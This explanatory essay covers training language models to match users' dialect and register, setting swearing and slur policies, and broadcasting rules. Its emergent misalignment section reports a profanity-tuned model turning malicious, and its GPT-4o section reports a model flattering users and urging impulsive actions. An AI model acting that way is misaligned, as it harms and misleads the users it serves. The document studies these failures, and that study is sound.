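- They expected models to answer dialect speakers more formally than equally informal speakers of Standard English. After preference training, this happened in none of 24 comparisons, and in 19 the replies to dialect speakers were slightly less formal.
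- They expected convergence to rise steadily as they added training pairs that rewarded it.

To test the last prediction, they repeated the preference training of OLMo-2-1B, a very small model, with extra pairs in which the better reply was a dialect version of the worse one. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs made no difference to features the pairs did not contain. With 60,000 pairs, a third of all the data, convergence on those features rose by 0.043 on average, but the model also overshot. In one of four training runs, its replies to Singlish users contained the trained features at more than nine times the users' own rate. In every run, it also began using dialect features with people who wrote in Standard English.

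### Calibrated accommodation pairs

These extra pairs were one-sided, because the reply with more dialect always won. Kou and colleagues designed calibrated accommodation pairs (CAP) to teach the model when to stop. The method works as follows:

1. The model answers the Standard English version of a request.
2. A program makes two dialect versions of that answer. The matched version has dialect features at a density as close as possible to the user's, and never more than 1.25 times as high. The saturated version has them in every sentence.
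3. The researchers combine the three answers into the preference pairs below.

| Request | Better reply | Worse reply | What the pair penalises | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | Matched | Standard | Too little matching | Half |
| Dialect | Matched | Saturated | Too much matching | A quarter |
| Standard English | Standard | Saturated | Dialect the user never used | A quarter |

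If matching the user's density of dialect features means using them in three sentences of a ten-sentence answer, the model learns to prefer that answer to one that uses them in none or in all ten. For a user who writes in Standard English, it learns to prefer an answer with no dialect features.

The researchers trained OLMo-2-1B on 60,000 of these pairs and 120,000 of its original ones, then tested it on 300 new requests. The next table compares the results with those from other training data. All figures are differences from a control model whose extra pairs contained no dialect, and convergence is measured only on features absent from the training pairs.

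| Training data | Gain in convergence | Dialect features per 100 words, Standard English users | Dialect features per 100 words, after a request for Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 0.173 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| One-sided pairs, original | 0.043 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| One-sided pairs, rebuilt | 0.201 | 0.38 | 2.42 |
| CAP without the pairs against too much matching | 0.583 | 0.04 | 7.36 |
| CAP without the Standard English pairs | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
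| Supervised fine-tuning on the matched replies | −0.001 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

When the researchers rebuilt the one-sided pairs with the CAP program, those pairs raised convergence slightly more than CAP did. The original one-sided pairs seemed to have only a quarter of CAP's effect, but they had been made with an older program. CAP's advantage is that it limits overshooting. With the rebuilt one-sided pairs, replies to Singlish users had more than ten times the users' density of trained features, against 0.79 times with CAP, and dialect also appeared in replies to people who hadn't used any.

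The fifth row is the most surprising. The Standard English pairs only reward the model for leaving dialect out, yet without them it hardly learned to use dialect. A possible explanation is that, for the same users, one of the other two types of pair rewards more dialect and the other rewards less. The Standard English pairs may teach the model that the right amount depends on who is asking. Only two training runs support this result, so it needs repeating.

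CAP met two of the five criteria that Kou and colleagues had set beforehand. It increased convergence and did not damage instruction-following. It failed on calibration, because its replies to AAE users had only 17 per cent of the users' dialect density, about the same as with one-sided pairs. It also failed to follow changes in the user's density closely enough, and it still used some dialect when users explicitly asked for Standard English. This last failure may be the worst of the three, because a person who kept using dialect after being asked to stop would seem to be making fun of the other speaker.

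CAP also did poorly on a larger model, Qwen3-8B. With a lighter form of training, it raised convergence by 0.017, just short of the researchers' minimum of 0.02, while one-sided pairs raised it by 0.154. So the evidence for CAP comes from one model with about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

The measurements have gaps too. A rule-based program produced the dialect in the requests, and nobody rated how natural it sounded. The detectors could count only a few AAE features reliably. Of the three AAE features in the request about the sister, only "y'all" counted towards the convergence ratio.

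### Whether speakers want an answer in their own dialect

Kou and colleagues leave it to a dialect's speakers to decide whether a model should use that dialect. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English a model should use in situations such as customer service, email and text messages. For each situation, participants could choose mainstream English, African American English (AAE), automatic matching, a switch that the user controls, or no preference. Most favoured either mainstream English or the switch. They leaned towards mainstream English for email and were more open to automatic matching in text messages.

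A survey can show only what people think they would like. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) had 498 speakers of African American English (AAE) and 487 speakers of queer slang answer hard questions about short videos. Participants could accept or ignore suggestions, prepared in advance, from two chatbots, one writing in Standard English and the other in the participant's own variety.

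AAE speakers relied slightly more on the chatbot that used Standard English, by 0.12 standard deviations, although the researchers had predicted that people would rely more on the one that talked like them. They also trusted the Standard English chatbot more, by 0.19, and preferred it by 0.44 when asked to choose. One participant wrote that the other chatbot's AAE "sounds like a joke and not natural". Speakers of queer slang had no overall preference. The chatbot that used their slang gave them a stronger sense that someone was there, but it also frustrated them more. One wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!", while others felt mocked.

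These results are compatible with the survey. A quiz is a task on which people want a correct answer, and Sandoval's participants also leaned towards mainstream English for tasks. The experiment doesn't show how AAE speakers would react in a relaxed chat, or to a model that wrote better AAE.

A chatbot's African American English (AAE) may be hard to improve in writing. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had AAE speakers judge chatbots that used AAE at different strengths. The written chatbots often did worse than one that used Standard English, but participants liked spoken chatbots that had an African American voice and used AAE lightly. When asked to write strong AAE, the models mostly respelled words to suggest pronunciation, more than three times per turn on average.

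Respelling can easily look like mockery. Sandoval and colleagues had another 228 Black Americans rate AAE written by models, and on average they did not find it mocking or offensive. But a rater strongly agreed that one text was making fun of Black speech. That text spelled "to" as "tuh" and "was" as "wuz". Most Americans pronounce "was" as "wuz", so the second respelling doesn't record a difference in sound and only makes the speaker look uneducated.

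Dialects also differ in vocabulary and spelling, which may be safer to match than grammar. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) asked linguists who were native speakers of various Englishes to review a standard catalogue of dialect grammar. For some dialects, the linguists wanted models to avoid up to 90 per cent of the features, including many that people commonly use. The researchers then showed pairs of assistant replies to speakers of six varieties, from Australian to Nigerian English. In each pair, one reply used grammar that a user might use, and the other used only the grammar that the linguists had approved for a model. The speakers preferred the restrained reply in 81 per cent of pairs and the fuller one in 4 per cent. The restrained replies still used local words and spellings, such as "hot press" for an Irish user's linen closet.

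Although that comparison did not include AAE, its result suggests another way to interpret the difference that Kou and colleagues found. A model that adopts a user's spelling but not their grammar may be reflecting prejudice, but it is also doing roughly what many speakers say they want.

Together, these studies support a default in which the model understands the user's dialect fully, answers in plain English with the user's own spelling and everyday words, and uses dialect grammar when asked. CAP trains a model to match dialect grammar automatically, which most of the people in these studies did not want. Its design could still help with aspects of style that people do expect others to match, such as formality or length, though nobody has yet tested it on those.

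### A model that learned to swear at everyone

Training a model's style can also change its other behaviour. Emergent misalignment is a model's bad behaviour on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Earlier researchers had produced it by fine-tuning models on computer code with security holes. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* tests whether a change of wording alone can also cause it in the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

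The experimenter had the model write about random Wikipedia topics and had a second model add swearing without changing the facts. Two models then checked every result and rejected any that insulted the reader or added new claims. About 2,000 replies remained. The experimenter fine-tuned one copy of Llama on these and another, as a control, on the original clean replies. Both copies then answered the questions from the earlier research.

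The swearing copy became ruder, more opinionated and less coherent. When a user wrote "hey I feel bored", it called them a "pussy" and demanded details. When offered one wish, it once asked for help tracking down a woman who had left it. An automatic judge scored many such replies as badly misaligned. The experimenter read the 75 worst-scoring replies and found 10 clearly malicious and 2 merely selfish. The rest were mostly what one might expect from a character who swears a lot. The control copy produced no malicious replies. The experimenter thinks this supports OpenAI's theory that fine-tuning can make a model adopt a whole persona.

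The judge was biased against swearing. An earlier judge had given 10 out of 100 to a harmless but profane description of the Svalbard seed vault, so the experimenter switched to another model and told it to consider only the content. The new judge still marked down some harmless replies that contained swearing. A developer who used such a judge in preference training would teach a model to avoid all swearing, even when the user had asked for it.

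The experiment has other weaknesses. It used one small model, and one person did nearly all the reading. That person read only the replies that a biased judge had scored lowest, so the figure of 10 in 75 is a poor estimate of how often the model was malicious overall. The control copy trained on all the original replies, not just those whose sweary versions had passed the checks. The experimenter also read only 30 of the accepted replies, so some hostility may have remained in the training data.

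The most important limitation for register is that every training reply contained swearing, although no user had sworn or asked for it. From 2,000 examples, the model learned to swear at strangers who ask about a Wikipedia topic. People who do that tend to be rude in other ways, so it isn't surprising that the model became rude in other ways too. Like the one-sided pairs, this data had no examples of when not to use the style. A more useful test would include clean replies to most users and swearing only for those who invited it, then check whether the wider changes still appeared.

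### Matching a style and agreeing with the user

Developers can also try to teach tone by rewarding replies that users like. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, partly to make its personality feel more intuitive. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

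One of the changes was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI describes the results as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could delay a release. The testers noticed the change in the model's manner, but the more serious change was in what it would agree with.

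A developer can vary the two separately. Suppose someone writes, "quitting tmrw, no notice, boss can do one lol".

| | Agrees | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | "Do it. You owe him nothing." | "Ha, fair. Check your contract first though, or you could lose a month's pay." |
| Formal | "Resigning without notice seems entirely reasonable." | "I would advise you to check your notice period before you resign." |

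If the user gives the first casual reply a thumbs-up, the developer can't tell whether they liked the tone or the encouragement, and training will reward both. Preference pairs can separate the two if the replies in each pair differ in only one of them. Ranking the casual warning above the formal warning teaches the model which tone to use, and ranking the casual warning above the casual encouragement teaches the model to keep its judgement when it uses casual language.

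Friendliness can never be fully separated from agreement, because agreeing with people is one way of being friendly, as Brown and Levinson's concept of positive politeness implies. But the casual warning gives the same advice as the formal one, and a developer can check that it does.

### What the training data would need to contain

Data for teaching register would therefore contain the same content written for different audiences, and include many cases where the style should not change. For example, the data might show a shop's assistant telling different customers that their refund will arrive by Friday.

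| Situation | Better reply | Worse reply |
|---|---|---|
| "hey any news on my refund??" | "Yep, it'll be with you by Friday!" | "We wish to advise that your refund will arrive by Friday." |
| A widow asks about her late husband's order | "I'm sorry for your loss. The refund will reach you by Friday." | "Yep, it'll be with you by Friday!" |
| The casual customer wants a letter to the bank about the refund | A formal letter | A letter in the customer's own style |
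| A customer writes in AAE | The same relaxed answer as for anyone else | The same answer in imitated AAE |
| A customer asks for Standard English | Standard English from then on | Standard English with some dialect left in |
| A customer pastes in a courier's abusive message | A polite answer | An answer that swears |

The cheerful reply is right in the first row and wrong in the second, so the model can't succeed by learning that one wording is always better. In the last four rows, copying the nearest style would be a mistake. The date is the same in every row, so the developer can check that a change of tone hasn't changed the facts.

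Ordinary preference data probably has too few examples like these. Kou and colleagues had to make them a third of the data before the training affected a small model. A more capable model might need fewer, but their weak result on Qwen3-8B doesn't support that.

Oh and colleagues show how a developer could produce large amounts of such data. They had models write conversations in American English, then convert them into eight other varieties of English, with separate rules for the user's turns and the assistant's. After training on this data, small models given a list of replies chose the right one for the dialect about 90 per cent of the time in single-turn conversations, up from 30 per cent. Choosing a reply is easier than writing one, however, and the rules depended on native speakers. Data for bereaved customers or teenagers would likewise need people who know how those audiences react.

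The developer should also keep some audiences out of the training data for testing. Kou and colleagues did this with Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English, and CAP raised convergence on them by 0.150, nearly as much as on unseen features of AAE and Singlish. If the shop's assistant wrote a suitable letter to a judge without having trained on any, it would have learned something more general than how to write to the kinds of customers in its training data.

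## When a fixed ban is better than judgement

A model that can write a suitable letter to a judge will still be wrong about what language some readers find acceptable. The harm from these mistakes depends on the word. An unwelcome "damn" is a small annoyance, while an unwelcome slur can hurt the user and other people. A developer can decide whether to ban a word by considering how much harm its misuse would do.

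### How sure a model has to be

Let q be the model's probability that a word fits the context. Let A be the cost of using the word when it doesn't fit, and B the cost of withholding it when it does. If the model uses the word, the expected cost is (1 − q)A. If it withholds the word, the expected cost is qB. Using the word is better when

(1 − q)A < qB

which rearranges to

q > A / (A + B)

If an unwelcome swearword does twice as much harm as leaving out a welcome one, A is 2 and B is 1, which gives the 67 per cent threshold used earlier for swearing in a casual chat. A word filter can take the same two harms into account, but it uses a single probability for all uses of a word, while a model can estimate q for each conversation.

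Suppose someone writes "God damn this spreadsheet" and the model could reply with a "damn" of its own. Either mistake would be trivial, so A and B are both 1 and the threshold is 50 per cent. If q is 80 per cent given the user's wording, the expected loss is 0.2 for using the word and 0.8 for leaving it out, so the model should use it.

Suppose a user wants the model to talk like his friends, who use a reclaimed slur. With A at 200 and B at 1, the threshold is 200/201, or 99.5 per cent. A model that is 95 per cent sure should still withhold the slur, because the expected harm is 10 if it uses the slur and 0.95 if it doesn't.

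If q for the slur can't reliably exceed 99.5 per cent in any conversation, a model that applies the formula correctly will never use the word, just as if it were banned. A ban changes the result only when the model overestimates q, and in that case the ban is better.

The result changes when withholding the word does real damage. If a user needs an exact translation of a court transcript, B might be 20, which lowers the threshold to 91 per cent, and the request itself puts q close to 100 per cent. A developer can therefore ban a slur from the model's own speech and still allow it in a quotation the user has asked for.

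### Why the estimates must be calibrated

A model's estimates are calibrated if the word fits in about 90 per cent of the cases where the model puts q at 90 per cent, and likewise at every other level. Small errors hardly matter when the threshold is 50 per cent; for example, a model that estimates 80 when the truth is 70 still makes the right choice. But with a threshold of 99.5 per cent, a model that estimates 99.7 when the truth is 97 makes the wrong choice, and the expected loss rises from about 1 to 6. Overestimates are also especially common among the cases that pass a high threshold, because overestimating q can push a case over it.

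Estimates this close to certainty are hard to check. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 200 permitted uses of a slur are out of place, a developer would need to review about 600 of them without finding a mistake. Someone would also have to label those cases correctly, but community members judging posts with the n-word agreed no more than would be expected by chance. For a mild swear word, a few dozen labelled conversations would probably be enough.

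A New Zealand survey shows roughly how much context can change q. For the Broadcasting Standards Authority's *Language that may offend in broadcasting* (2025), 1,501 adults judged 31 words in 12 broadcast settings. The table shows the share of people who did not call a word unacceptable, which is a rough estimate of q for a random listener.

| Word | Stand-up comedy after 8.30pm | TV drama or comedy, 7pm to 8.30pm | Breakfast radio host |
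|---|---|---|---|
| "Arsehole" | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| "Fuck" | 56% | 42% | 26% |
| The n-word (*-er* form) | 22% | 16% | 11% |

With a threshold of 50 per cent, a comedian could say "arsehole" but a breakfast host could not. The n-word doesn't come near that threshold in any setting. Many respondents wanted a ban, with 70 per cent calling the n-word totally unacceptable in every setting, compared with 38 per cent for "fuck". These are opinions about broadcasting, so the percentages don't apply to a private chat. But they suggest that a model gains more from judging context for a swearword than for a severe slur.

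### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice. They can forbid driving faster than 30 miles an hour, or they can forbid driving at an unreasonable speed. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls the first kind of law a rule, because lawmakers settle its content before anyone acts, and the second a standard, because a court settles its content afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, since someone has to determine the right limit, while a standard takes more work each time a driver or a court has to apply it. Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and takes much the same form each time.

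A rule, such as a list of banned words, also forbids some harmless conduct and allows some harmful conduct. A speed limit of 30, for example, forbids a careful driver to go faster on an empty road but allows someone to do 29 in thick fog.

A fixed rule can still be detailed. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a law is from when its content is fixed. A developer can publish the rule "No slurs, except in an exact quotation that the user has requested" in advance, even though it is more detailed than a list of words.

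A trained sense of register works more like a standard. The developer shapes it beforehand, but users find out what it allows only when they get a reply. A chat assistant makes an enormous number of decisions about register, which would normally favour a rule. But it already has to process the conversation to write an answer, so judging the register takes little extra computation. Most of the added work is in checking afterwards whether it judged well.

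### The case for bans, and the replies to it

A fixed ban is more predictable than a model's judgement and easier to inspect. A bank that bans a word from its assistant can promise customers that the word won't appear, and an auditor can read the whole list. With judgement, a developer can publish examples and repeat the same tests after every update, but these only sample what the model might do. The ban's guarantee is narrow, though, since the assistant could still insult a customer without using a banned word.

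Bans also apply to everyone alike, whereas a model might swear with some users and not others based on who it thinks they are. In the New Zealand survey, 72 per cent of women aged 60 and over found "fuck" unacceptable, compared with 42 per cent of men aged 40 to 59. A model that followed those averages would misjudge the 28 per cent of older women who don't object to the word and the 42 per cent of middle-aged men who do. It can avoid this by relying on what users write and ask for. But a ban that applies to everyone can still have unequal effects. The blocklist for Google's C4 corpus removed pages in AAE far more often than pages in White-aligned English.

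A fixed ban also gives users no reason to lie about why they want a banned word. If the model uses judgement instead, someone who wants to abuse a colleague can say that the message is for a novel. If every honest user and half of the dishonest ones say this, the claim doubles the odds that the user is honest. Once people learn that it works, all the dishonest users will say it too, and it will no longer be evidence of honesty. But many such lies are harmless, as when an adult invents a novel to get a rude limerick. The model needs to be suspicious mainly when a false claim would help the user hurt someone else.

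A ban makes most sense where the users are children. On a homework service for eight-year-olds, strong swearing is almost never appropriate, so a ban blocks almost no useful replies and prevents swearing when the model misjudges what is appropriate. This reasoning does not apply to a service for adults. The homework service also needs judgement, because a reply without swearwords can still frighten or humiliate a child.

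Finally, a user may forward a reply to people the model never addressed. Let r be the chance that the reply reaches such people and F the harm the word would do to them. This harm can occur even if the word suited the user, so the expected cost of using it becomes (1 − q)A + rF, and the condition becomes

q > (A + rF) / (A + B)

For "damn", a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 1 raises the threshold from 50 to 55 per cent. For the slur, a 1 per cent chance of a harm of 200 raises it to 202/201. No probability can exceed 1, so the model should withhold the slur even if it is certain that the user would welcome it. This happens whenever the expected harm, rF, is greater than the benefit, B.

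For a slur in casual conversation, the risk to other readers is the best argument for a ban, because that risk exists even when the model judges its user correctly. However, the user shares responsibility for a reply they forward, and a model can take more care with a letter than with a joke. The formula also doesn't rule out the court transcript, where the higher B keeps the threshold at 92 per cent.

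### Isolated swearwords in the United States

For decades, broadcasting regulators have had to choose between rules and standards. In the United States, a federal statute bans "any obscene, indecent, or profane language" on air. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began to enforce it in the 1970s, and its indecency restrictions apply to broadcasts between 6am and 10pm. In *Pacifica* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's approach because broadcasts reached people everywhere and children could easily access them, according to Midpage's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc*.

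Under the FCC's 2001 guidelines, a key question was whether a broadcast dwelled on the offending material or repeated it at length, so a single swearword seemed fairly safe. Fox then aired two live broadcasts that each contained isolated expletives, including one from the singer Cher at a 2002 awards show. Justia (2012) explains that the FCC declared only after these broadcasts, in its Golden Globes Order, that a fleeting expletive could break the law. The FCC then found that both Fox broadcasts had broken it.

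The dispute reached the Supreme Court twice. In 2009 the Court held that the change of policy was neither arbitrary nor capricious. An appeals court then found the policy unconstitutionally vague. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled against the FCC without deciding whether the policy violated freedom of speech, according to *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University. IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, reports that the Court threw out the penalties because the broadcasters had not had fair notice, but left the policy unchanged.

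FCC v. Fox is weak evidence against strict bans, since the FCC lost over its timing. It is better evidence that people need to know the rules before they act. An AI developer that tightens a filter without announcing it puts its business customers in a similar position to the broadcasters, because a product that was acceptable may start to fail with no explanation.

### Ofcom's mixture of rules and context

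Ofcom, the United Kingdom's communications regulator, restricts when broadcasters can use offensive language, but states that its Broadcasting Code doesn't ban any type of language outright. Under Ofcom's *Section one* (2021), television channels must not broadcast "the most offensive language" before the 9pm watershed, and radio stations must not do so when children are particularly likely to be listening. At those times, broadcasters can use milder offensive language only if the context justifies it.

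Ofcom applies the fixed part strictly. In September 2025 a guest on the channel Talk said "cunt" at 11.44 in the morning while quoting a social media post. RadioToday's *Talk in breach after radio guest drops a C-bomb before lunch* reports that Ofcom accepted that the word was relevant to the discussion but still found a breach. In May 2026 ITV2 removed the swearing from a morning programme's audio but left "fuck" and "fucking" in the subtitles, and Ofcom again found a breach. So before 9pm Ofcom is no more lenient about an isolated swearword than the FCC became, but British broadcasters know the rule beforehand.

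They also have a good idea of which words it covers, because Ofcom surveys the public and publishes the results. The research company Ipsos surveyed 4,289 adults and held 24 focus groups and 10 in-depth interviews for Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026). At least 1,000 people rated each of 183 terms, and for the first time Ofcom published separate ratings for before and after the watershed. Participants judged language by what the broadcast contained, how it went out, who was speaking and why. They generally found swearing less harmful than discriminatory language, and thought some racial terms harmful at any hour.

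Contextual judgement can go wrong even when experienced people exercise it. In July 2020 a white BBC reporter said the n-word in full while covering a racist attack on a young Black hospital worker in Bristol. Senior editors had approved its use, the presenter and the reporter both gave warnings, and the victim's family had asked the BBC to report the language exactly. More than 18,000 people complained to the BBC. Ofcom concluded in *Points West BBC News* (2021) that the context didn't justify the word. It said viewers couldn't have known the family's wishes, and doubted that knowing them would have been enough. The same gap in context arises when a user forwards part of a chat with an AI model to people who haven't seen the rest.

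### From broadcasting to a private chat

A breakfast show has one script for all its listeners, so even if 26 per cent of them don't mind "fuck", the host can't say it only to them. A chat assistant answers each user separately, and the user can ask for the word or object to it. The assistant's q can therefore be much closer to 0 or 1 than a broadcaster's, so the case for banning ordinary swearing is weaker for an assistant.

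The Supreme Court's reasons in *Pacifica* also apply less well to a conversation that an adult chose to start. Ofcom's participants were more tolerant of offensive language on video-on-demand, where viewers have more choice and control. For the BBC's online material, Ofcom has proposed dropping the watershed and replacing specific rules on offensive language with examples in guidance.

The distinction between swearwords and slurs probably does carry over from broadcasting to AI models, because a slur can harm people outside the conversation whatever the medium. A quick apology is probably valuable in both settings too. Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio revealed* (2021) found people more relaxed about accidental swearing when an apology quickly followed, and an assistant can apologise and stop in its next message.

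When the BBC made its mistake in Bristol, thousands of people heard the same sentence and could complain about it. Private chats lack this safeguard. If an assistant insults one user in 10,000, each insulted user sees a single bad reply and may put it down to chance, so the developer has to look for the pattern.

### Combining a ban with judgement

A developer can ban a few words, send others for a second look and leave the rest to the model. The formula helps to sort words into these groups. Suppose a word appears in 100 replies and is acceptable in 80. A person or a slower model takes a second look and judges 95 per cent of the replies correctly, wrongly blocking four and letting one bad reply through. The table gives the total cost when B is 1, excluding the second look itself.

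| Cost of a wrong use (A) | Allow all | Block all | Take a second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 6 |
| 20 | 400 | 80 | 24 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 80 | 204 |

For the most harmful word, where A is 200, blocking every reply that contains it is better than using a second check that is right 95 per cent of the time. A reply that passes the check has a 76/77 (98.7 per cent) chance of being acceptable, which is below the 99.5 per cent needed to allow it. When A is 20, the threshold is only 95.2 per cent, so replies that pass the check can be allowed.

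The banned list should therefore be short and contain only words whose misuse does exceptional harm. For each word, the developer should measure how many blocked replies were acceptable and how many bad uses got through in other spellings and languages. RadioToday's *Sabras Radio found in breach over offensive lyrics* (2026) describes a similar failure in radio, where a station played a track with 18 uses of "motherfucker" in Punjabi and English in the afternoon. The presenter had taken the track for a radio edit.

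For strong words below that level, a match can trigger a review instead of a block. After the Bristol report, the BBC began requiring a division head's approval to broadcast racist language. Approval helps only if someone notices the word first. In February 2026, John Davidson, a campaigner who has Tourette syndrome, shouted a racial slur at the BAFTA film awards. The BBC's broadcast still included the slur, though it began two hours after the event, according to WYSU's *BAFTAs apologize after guest with Tourette syndrome uses racial slur during ceremony* (2026). RTÉ's *BBC breached editorial standards with BAFTA slur broadcast* (2026) reports that the BBC's complaints unit later found the breach unintentional. A program searching an accurate transcript for a few words could have alerted the editors.

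An automatic flag and a careful reviewer therefore make up for each other's weaknesses. The developer should measure how often the reviewer overturns a flag, how often each kind of decision is wrong, and how long users wait. It should also check a sample of unflagged replies, since the reviewer never sees those. Given the Bristol case, it may help to have the reviewer read the reply twice, once with the whole conversation and once as a stranger would receive it.

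Operators can also choose settings for each product, much as OpenAI's Model Spec lets a company's instructions outrank a user's. A children's tutor might block all swearing, a bank might keep it out of the assistant's own speech, and a fiction editor might allow it in the text but not in comments about the text. To compare settings, the developer can run the same requests under each one and count banned words that get through, acceptable requests that the model refuses, and changes to the facts or advice. The developer should also find out how many operators never change the default, because a strict list that suits a bank would make a sexual health service useless.

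All three designs need a measure of overblocking for each group of users, because an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose a service receives 98,000 acceptable messages from straight users and wrongly blocks 98 of them, and receives 2,000 from gay users and wrongly blocks 60. The overall error rate is 0.16 per cent, but it is 3 per cent for gay users and 0.1 per cent for straight users. To find such gaps without asking every user about their sexuality or guessing it, the developer can pay volunteers from different groups to write ordinary messages and judge the results. It can repeat the test whenever it changes the list, the reviewer or the model.
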